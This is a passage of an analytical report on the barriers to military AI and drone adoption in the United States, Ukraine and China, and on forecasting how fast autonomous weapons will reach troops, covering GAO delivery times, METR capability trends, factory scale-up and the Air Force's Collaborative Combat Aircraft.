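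Part of that conclusion has proved wrong. Ukraine reached mass production within two years because its drones were simple enough for small workshops to build. The adoption challenge has held up much better, because Ukraine's drones depend on repair workshops, pilot schools, relay aircraft and satellite links. It also explains the problems with the Shadow's runway and Snakehead's submarine, and predicts these two failures more directly than Horowitz's theory does. But it does little to explain the case of a machine that is simply too loud.

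In Steckler's summary, Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that a state gains a decisive military advantage from its ability to spread a technology, not merely to invent it, and calls the opposite belief the "innovation fallacy". Two episodes fit this view. The American military funded research behind walking robots that a Chinese company now sells cheaply, and American forces went to war with Iran using a copy of an Iranian drone. But Ding compares the power of whole countries, so the argument can't explain why one programme in a country succeeds and another fails.

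### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler's scheme is the most detailed of the four and the only one designed for military AI. Steckler divides the obstacles into eight barriers and predicts how a total war against an equal opponent would affect them.

| Barrier | Example from the cases | Effect of a total war, according to Steckler |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Full autonomy in Ukraine | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
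| Cultural inertia | Shadow with Apaches | Gives way after early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator's contracts | Speed up |
| Political obstacles | Dispute with Anthropic | Mostly disappear |
| Industrial challenges | Replicator's factories | Output rises, but labour stays expensive and some parts stay scarce |
| Testing and evaluation | Engine rule for uncrewed ships | Shorter tests, with some minimum standard |
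| Integration complexities | Snakehead | Remain difficult however urgent the need |
| Oversight constraints | Approval of air strikes | Some approvals speed up, but people stay in charge |

The scheme is too broad to explain past cases well. Almost any failure will fit under one of its eight headings. The headings also overlap, as Steckler acknowledges, and the Shadow is an example of both cultural inertia and poor integration. Steckler says that technical problems come first, but the scheme doesn't predict which of the other barriers will stop a given system.

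The predictions about war are more useful because they could turn out to be wrong. Ukraine's experience agrees with most of them, but this is weak confirmation because Steckler used that experience to make the predictions. Older wars provide a better check. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire, which supports the view that urgency doesn't solve technical problems. In Iraq, American troops urgently requested vehicles that could withstand mines, but hundreds of people died because of delays of several years. This suggests that bureaucratic obstacles are removed only when a war threatens the country itself, which is why Steckler limits the prediction to total war.

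### How far the record carries over to China

Apart from Ukraine and Russia's Uran-9, this record is American. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes much less about its failures, but Chinese specialists discuss its problems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) covers 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that described barriers to military AI. Twenty came from people at the PLA or its academies and 16 from the defence industry.

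American officers would recognise many of the complaints. Writers from a naval academy said the PLA recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others worried that jamming would cut the links to drones, that underwater drones could barely communicate over long distances, and that developers were building systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions" without common standards. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead.

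The articles also describe the AI itself as unreliable, hard to explain and easy to deceive. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training its software, and exercises are a poor substitute. The articles therefore support both explanations, weak AI and poor integration.

The way Bresnick chose the articles means they can't show which limits matter more. The search looked for articles that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". It would find an article about unreliable algorithms but could easily miss one about a robot's engine. Bresnick also set aside the writers' concerns about staffing and ways of fighting, which are close to doctrine. Some writers may also have softened their criticism of the PLA to protect their careers.

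More recent reports fill part of that gap. In May 2026 the PLA's official newspaper complained that some units treated new equipment as "treasured assets" and locked it away. Others had not studied how their new systems worked, and soldiers' trust in them was limited (The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026)). The newspaper named no units and did not say how common the problem was. American squadrons left their Shadow drones behind for the opposite reason, because they thought the drones weren't worth taking.

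A month earlier, the same newspaper had praised a deputy brigade commander who stayed late to solve coordination problems between crewed and uncrewed mine-clearing equipment, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*. The Army War College's *The PLA's Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase* explains that one of the newspaper's main purposes is to present good examples for other units to copy. Both stories are therefore lessons for officers, not surveys. Still, an army has little reason to publish such lessons if its units already use the equipment well.

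Plans to buy equipment are weaker evidence, because a request to a supplier is several steps away from regular use by a unit. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the PLA wants from AI in command, intelligence and targeting.

The physical constraints should apply fully to China, since a petrol engine is just as loud there. Problems with data, training and trust seem to apply too. The manufacturing constraint does not, because Chinese companies make about 90 percent of the drones in the American commercial market and more than 80 percent worldwide, Steckler reports. A Chinese Replicator would therefore be much less likely to run short of drones or parts, except for advanced chips, which China still depends on foreign suppliers for.

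Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making could also limit what it gains from AI that helps commanders decide. As with Maven, a fast recommendation saves little time if approval is still slow.

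## Forecasting how fast and in what form militaries adopt AI

American plans for military robots have often missed their target dates by years. Planners tended to assume that a machine that nearly worked would soon reach the troops. AI now improves much faster than it did then, and it can shorten some of the work between a trial and regular use. But it will speed up software and paperwork far more than building factories, making repairs or training troops. Unless a major war breaks out, AI will probably spread fastest in offices and intelligence centres over the next five years or so. A few large autonomous aircraft and ships will follow, while people will still fly most of the cheap drones.

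### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the defence act for 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015. The actual share was close to zero, since the US military had no armed ground robots in its inventory around then. In 2025 the Army cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle.

Congress may have set the goal in the law high to push the services, so it isn't quite a forecast. But the Army's own plans were just as optimistic. The Army expected the first robots from Future Combat Systems, a huge programme of linked vehicles, drones and sensors, by 2008, but had cancelled them by 2011.

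The National Research Council, which advised the Army on these robots in 2002, did much better. It mainly ranked the obstacles, and most of its judgements have held up.

| Judgement in 2002 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perception, a robot's ability to sense and interpret its surroundings, should be the top research priority | Right. In 2020 the Army's software still couldn't tell a puddle from a deep hole |
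| Combining the parts into one working system will probably be the hardest technical step in fielding | Partly right. The Robotic Combat Vehicle had trouble with its radio, sensors and software, but the Army gave its price as a reason for cancelling it |
| Robots won't get close to one soldier each before 2025 | Right. Each Robotic Combat Vehicle needed two operators in 2024 |
| Users will stay sceptical until trial vehicles prove useful and robust | Right for the US Army. In Ukraine, front-line units wanted small drones before their leaders did |

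The council had the easier task because a list of hard problems stays accurate longer than a predicted date. None of its four main recommendations dealt with price or jamming, which later mattered a great deal. Still, it gave a clear warning in 2002, when it found no evidence that existing software could drive a robot across country at useful speeds in combat. The Army expected to have such robots six years later.

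Forecasters can be too cautious, as Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli were about the spread of drones. Some programmes have kept to ambitious schedules. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the F-15EX, an updated version of an older fighter jet, moved into full production within five years. The LUCAS attack drone was in combat less than a year after its contract. Both relied on technology that already worked, so a forecaster should ask how much of a new system depends on unproven technology.

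### Why capability forecasts mislead

A capability forecast estimates when software will pass a test. Before ordinary units can use a machine built around that software, an army has to decide what it wants, find the money, sign a contract, test the hardware, set up production and train people to run and repair the machine. Many of these steps can't start until an earlier one ends, so speeding up one step saves at most the time that step used to take.

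Suppose a programme lasts 12 years and its autonomy software takes three of them, with everything else waiting. If AI makes that work ten times faster, it takes 0.3 years instead of three. The programme saves 2.7 years and still lasts 9.3. In general, if a programme lasts T years and a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the new length is

T × (1 − p + p/s)

In the example T is 12, p is 0.25 and s is 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster part will speed up a whole program.

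| What becomes faster | New length | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Software, ten times | 9.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Software, instantly | 9 years | 3 years |
| Everything except the software, twice | 7.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Software ten times, everything else twice | 4.8 years | 7.2 years |

If software takes three years of a twelve-year programme, finishing it overnight would save about three years, while doubling the speed of the other nine years' work would save four and a half. The three-year share is only an illustration, and it will be larger for a programme that consists mostly of software. Faster software may also save less time than its share suggests. If the software team works alongside a hardware team that needs four years, faster software saves nothing, because the programme still has to wait for the hardware.

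### How long American weapons take

Twelve years is a realistic length for a large programme. GAO found that the average time from start to first usable capability across the Pentagon's 75 major weapon programmes had risen to just over 12 years. At that point, some units have the system and can operate and maintain it, so the milestone marks the start of fielding rather than adoption.

The 43 programmes that had reached that point took 11 years on average. Another 17 that had not yet reached it expected to take about 12 years and five months. These estimates are probably too low, because the average leaves out six programmes that have yet to set new dates, and others have delayed tests and production decisions without changing their final date.

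These averages are a poor guide to small drones. They cover the most expensive programmes, including submarines, aircraft carriers and satellites, which would take many years under any system. Replicator missed its target of thousands of drones in two years but delivered hundreds. The averages are more relevant to a large autonomous ship or combat aircraft.

The Pentagon also has a faster route for prototypes and early production, which should take no more than five years. Of the 40 programmes that GAO examined on this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, which weakens the case for blaming operational constraints alone. However, the immature technology could be engines or sensors as well as software, so the figure doesn't show how often it was AI.

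Two other programmes show how a prototype can fail to become a usable product. The Army has tried three times in eight years to buy augmented-reality headgear, which projects information into a soldier's view, and still has no operational capability, according to another GAO report from June 2026. A new control system for GPS satellites, much of it software, spent more than 13 years in development and cost over $7 billion before the Air Force's head of purchasing recommended cancelling it. In 2019 GAO had found that the programme wasn't acting on its users' feedback and had a growing list of unsolved problems, so faster coding would have helped only if the programmers had known what the users needed.

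### How fast AI is improving

AI itself is improving on a timescale of months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and they count a task if the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The limit rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026.

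Something that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. Over eleven years, the average for a completed weapon programme, it would double about 37 times. No trend is likely to last that long, but the comparison shows why an army can't sensibly specify a weapon's AI at the start and leave it unchanged until delivery. GAO makes a similar complaint about American weapons in general, that programmes often build to requirements officials fixed years earlier.

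METR's time horizon trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The task lengths were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

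Real work is harder than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. If AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the tasks it handles at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. At the trend's own speed, these gaps amount to a delay of only about 18 or 19 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

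Both data sets bear on the claim that AI will soon do much of the engineering in weapon programmes, though neither covers driving through mud or recognising a camouflaged tank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define such a researcher as an AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world. If they are right, software will soon stop being the slow part of most programmes.

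### Can AI remove its own constraints?

The best argument against a forecast based on past delays is that AI can now work on the causes of those delays. It can design a quieter engine, write the code that links a drone to a helicopter, run thousands of simulated trials and warn mechanics before a pump fails. AI could do much less of this work when the Marines put their robot mule into storage. If AI makes the constraints that stopped past programmes easier to remove, those programmes would be a poor guide to future adoption.

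The argument is strongest for integration code. Steckler reports that engineers in Ukraine spend hours getting fast-changing AI software to run on a mix of handmade, 3D-printed and mass-produced drones. AI already does this kind of job well, and engineers can quickly check whether the result works.

| Step | What AI can shorten | What it can't shorten much |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, drawings and simulations | Building prototypes and finding out how they break |
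| Integration | Code that connects radios, sensors and weapons | Rebuilding a ship or submarine that has no room for the drone |
| Testing | Simulated trials and analysis of results | A 720-hour engine run, which takes 30 days |
| Production | Scheduling, inspection and the search for suppliers | Building a factory and making scarce parts |
| Power | Software that needs less energy | Getting a better battery into mass production |
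| Training | Lessons, simulators and simpler controls | Practice as a unit, in the field |
| Maintenance | Predicting failures and ordering parts | Making the part and fitting it |

Simulation can replace some field tests, but only if the simulated machine behaves like the real one. GAO found that few programmes had a full "digital twin", a computer model kept up to date with data from the real machine. There are also fewer people to check such models. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to Steckler. AI could take over part of their work, but people would still have to test vehicles on difficult terrain such as swamps.

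Building a new factory takes even longer. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that it takes at least two years in most Western countries and as little as six to nine months in China. If METR's trend continued, the tasks that AI can do would become about 100 times as long in the time a Western company took to build its factory. Converting an existing car plant is faster, taking six to ten months in the United States. Small drones need even less preparation, since Ukraine began making them in workshops.

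Past wartime production shows roughly how fast physical output can grow when money hardly matters. These figures, except those in the first row, come from Denain and Rivière or follow from their doubling times.

| What grew | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | 10 times |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.7 times |
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.5 times |
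| American fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times |
| American and European artillery shells, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 1.7 times |
| Drones of all kinds worldwide, 2022 to 2025 | 1.3 times |

The first row measures something different from the others, because a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful. Growth from a small base can also be faster than in any of the wartime examples. Ukrainian companies, for example, delivered 7.5 times as many ground robots in 2025 as in 2024.

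Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produces 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, enough for far more robots than anyone now builds. American forces have a smaller supply to draw on, because they want batteries that don't come from China. For a machine like the robot mule, energy per kilogram matters more than the number of batteries available. AI may help chemists find better cells, but the army would still have to wait for a factory to make them.

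The AI boom worsens the shortage of ship engines. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, an American company that builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders compete with data-centre builders for Caterpillar's production lines. The generators that data centres need use the same engines as the ships.

Training takes time even for a weapon that has been in service for decades. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and pilots began training soon afterwards. Steckler reports that the first jets arrived in August 2024 and that Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, although it had every reason to hurry. Better autonomy would reduce what a pilot has to learn, but mechanics and commanders would still need training.

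AI can remove some of the constraints on its own deployment, so forecasts based only on past delays will predict adoption too late. It will save the most time where the work is mostly code or documents. For a new vehicle or ship, faster engineering may save several years but still leave the total time above two years.

### Organisations, robot factories and war

Some forecasters think the speed of AI adoption will depend on organisations, whatever the technology can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the technology does. They also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks, which make up much of an officer's work in war.

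The Army's fitness test illustrates their view well. Steckler recounts that the Army began developing a new test in 2013 and settled on the current version in June 2025, after trials, changes and the involvement of Congress. This took 12 years even though the test needed no new technology. The example is a little unfair, because nothing urgent depended on the test. By contrast, the Pentagon signed up about half a million regular users for its GenAI.mil chatbots in nine months, without first having to reorganise any units.

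In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. That fits much of the American military record, but not Ukraine, where doing nothing was more dangerous than using a faulty drone.

Kapoor and colleagues ask whether bottlenecks can be eased, for example whether the clinical trials that hold up new drugs could be faster. The same question is useful for weapons. Congress could approve money sooner, and the Army could decide which unit owns a robot before buying it, but nobody can shorten a 30-day engine test without learning less from it.

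Others expect AI to transform industry as well as software. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, robots then replace them, and machines eventually build things atom by atom. Even this essay predicts that the industrial speed-up will start later than the one in AI research and happen more slowly.

In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. Binder estimates that physical output would double about once a year, instead of once every few decades. In an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder gives roughly the same figure even under heavy regulation.

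If that happened, shortages of spare parts and drones would shrink quickly, and a forecast based on today's factories would be useless within a few years. But the calculation assumes that machines can already do all physical work, so it is of little use for the years before that, when people still build the factories and fit the parts. Denain and Rivière cover that earlier period, assuming that ordinary engineers, managers and workers remain in charge. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is over when robots will be able to replace factory workers.

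Steckler puts more weight on politics and expects a total war to lower most barriers, but warns that once a major war has begun, it may be too late to rewrite doctrine, train people and replace Chinese parts. Haste can also make equipment unreliable. In Vietnam, American Marines had to rely on a new rifle, the M-16, that often failed because the military had rushed it into service.

A forecast should therefore state the conditions it assumes. In peacetime, with human workers in the factories, the past record is a reasonable guide to how quickly large machines will arrive. In a long war against an equal opponent, approvals and funding would speed up at once, cheap drones would follow within a year or two, and large ships would probably arrive too late to affect the war.

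### The likely shape

Office and analysis software should continue to spread first. It runs on computers that people already have, a bad answer usually does little harm if somebody checks it, and an update can reach every user in a day. Its main limits are data, security approval and computing capacity. The Pentagon took months to approve ChatGPT, which is very short compared with 12 years. Targeting software such as Maven will spread more slowly, because mistakes can kill people and commanders have to approve the attacks.

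Large autonomous aircraft and ships will probably come next, in small numbers. They have room for good sensors and powerful computers, and high-flying aircraft meet fewer obstacles than a ground robot in a forest. Each costs millions of dollars, which makes careful testing and a proper repair system worth paying for but also slows production.

Cheap drones will be far more numerous, and many are already in service. Replacing their pilots will take longer, because drones that cost a few hundred dollars can't carry much computing power and armies can train pilots in months. The Army's SkyFoundry scheme aims to make and buy millions of drones within two or three years. Steckler suggests that the Army may end up with an abundance of cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

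This last part of the forecast is the most likely to be wrong. Guidance software already takes over for the last stretch of some attacks. If models keep getting smaller and chips more efficient, a pilot's job could shrink to choosing an area and approving a target. People would then do much less of the flying, and one person might manage ten drones. Ground robots should take longer, since crossing rough ground requires more computing and someone usually has to fetch a robot that gets stuck.

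### The Air Force's combat drones

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, is the best current test of whether large autonomous machines can move from trials to regular use. The Air Force plans to field 500 by 2032, as Harper (2026) reports in *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*. If deliveries begin in 2027, it would need to receive more than 80 a year on average.

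Anduril and General Atomics build the Air Force's first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, while Shield AI and Collins Aerospace supply the software that flies the missions. Using separate suppliers avoids the common mistake of tying the software to the aircraft, and should make it easier to replace the software as AI improves, without waiting for a new aircraft.

Planning for sustainment, which covers repairs, spare parts and the people and companies that provide them, is at a much earlier stage. On 21 October 2026 Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who heads the command responsible for Air Force maintenance and supply, said that "we're just starting to develop the sustainment framework for the CCAs" and called this "very early". But airmen in an experimental unit were already inspecting Anduril's CCAs at a Nevada base in July. The Space Force asks its planners to request staff three years before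 a new system's integrated test, and by that standard the Air Force is not starting early.

The drones will also join a repair system that is short of people and parts. Hurry said the centre that looks after Air Force equipment had about 2,600 unfilled posts and the service needed $14 billion more for spares. Those shortages concern today's aircraft, which will compete with the new drones for mechanics. If a fifth of the 500 drones were waiting for parts, 100 would be grounded, which is more than a year's production.

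Hurry admitted that the Air Force had been "grossly inadequate" at forecasting which parts it would need. An AI tool called PANDA now predicts failures, so mechanics can take an aircraft out of service at a convenient time and have the part ready. Better predictions reduce spending on parts that nobody uses, but they don't close the $14 billion gap or the shortage of 2,600 people.

The drones may also need less upkeep than crewed fighters. Nobody has to fly them every week to stay in practice, so the Air Force could keep many in storage. That would reduce engine wear and the use of spare parts, but its mechanics and fighter pilots would have fewer chances to learn to work with the drones.

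### Signs to watch

Demonstrations and contract announcements are weak evidence of future adoption, because nearly every programme that later failed had plenty of both. Routine administrative facts are more useful for forecasting it.

| Sign | Latest figure or event | What would count against a slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | $14 billion short across the Air Force | Full funding for CCA spares before the first squadron forms |
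| Maintenance plan | The Air Force is "just starting" one for the CCA | A finished plan, with mechanics in post, by 2028 |
| Training places | The Army's course for small-drone operators runs six times a year, and Marine courses last 2 to 15 days | Places that grow as fast as drone orders, or drones that need almost no training |
| People per machine | Two operators for each Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2024 | One person managing several armed robots in an ordinary unit |
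| Technical readiness | 18 of 40 fast-track programmes began with immature technology | Most new programmes starting with technology that works |
| Delivery time | Just over 12 years on average for major programmes | New large systems reaching units in five years or less |

Some of these signs will change years before others. GAO's average includes programmes that began more than a decade ago, so it would stay high for years even if the Pentagon fixed every problem tomorrow. Budgets for spare parts and training places change much sooner, because a service that expects to use a machine has to pay for both before the machine arrives.

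A shortage of training places could mean either that the Pentagon has bought drones it can't use or that the drones have become so easy to fly that it needs fewer courses. The number of operators per drone helps to distinguish between the two. If training places and operators per drone both fall while units still complete their missions, autonomy is replacing pilots.

Ukraine would probably give the earliest sign that the forecast for cheap drones is wrong. It has the strongest reason to get by with fewer drone pilots, yet it was still recruiting thousands of them in 2026. If it cut its pilot schools while using as many attack drones as before, AI would have removed the need for trained pilots as one of the main limits on their use.
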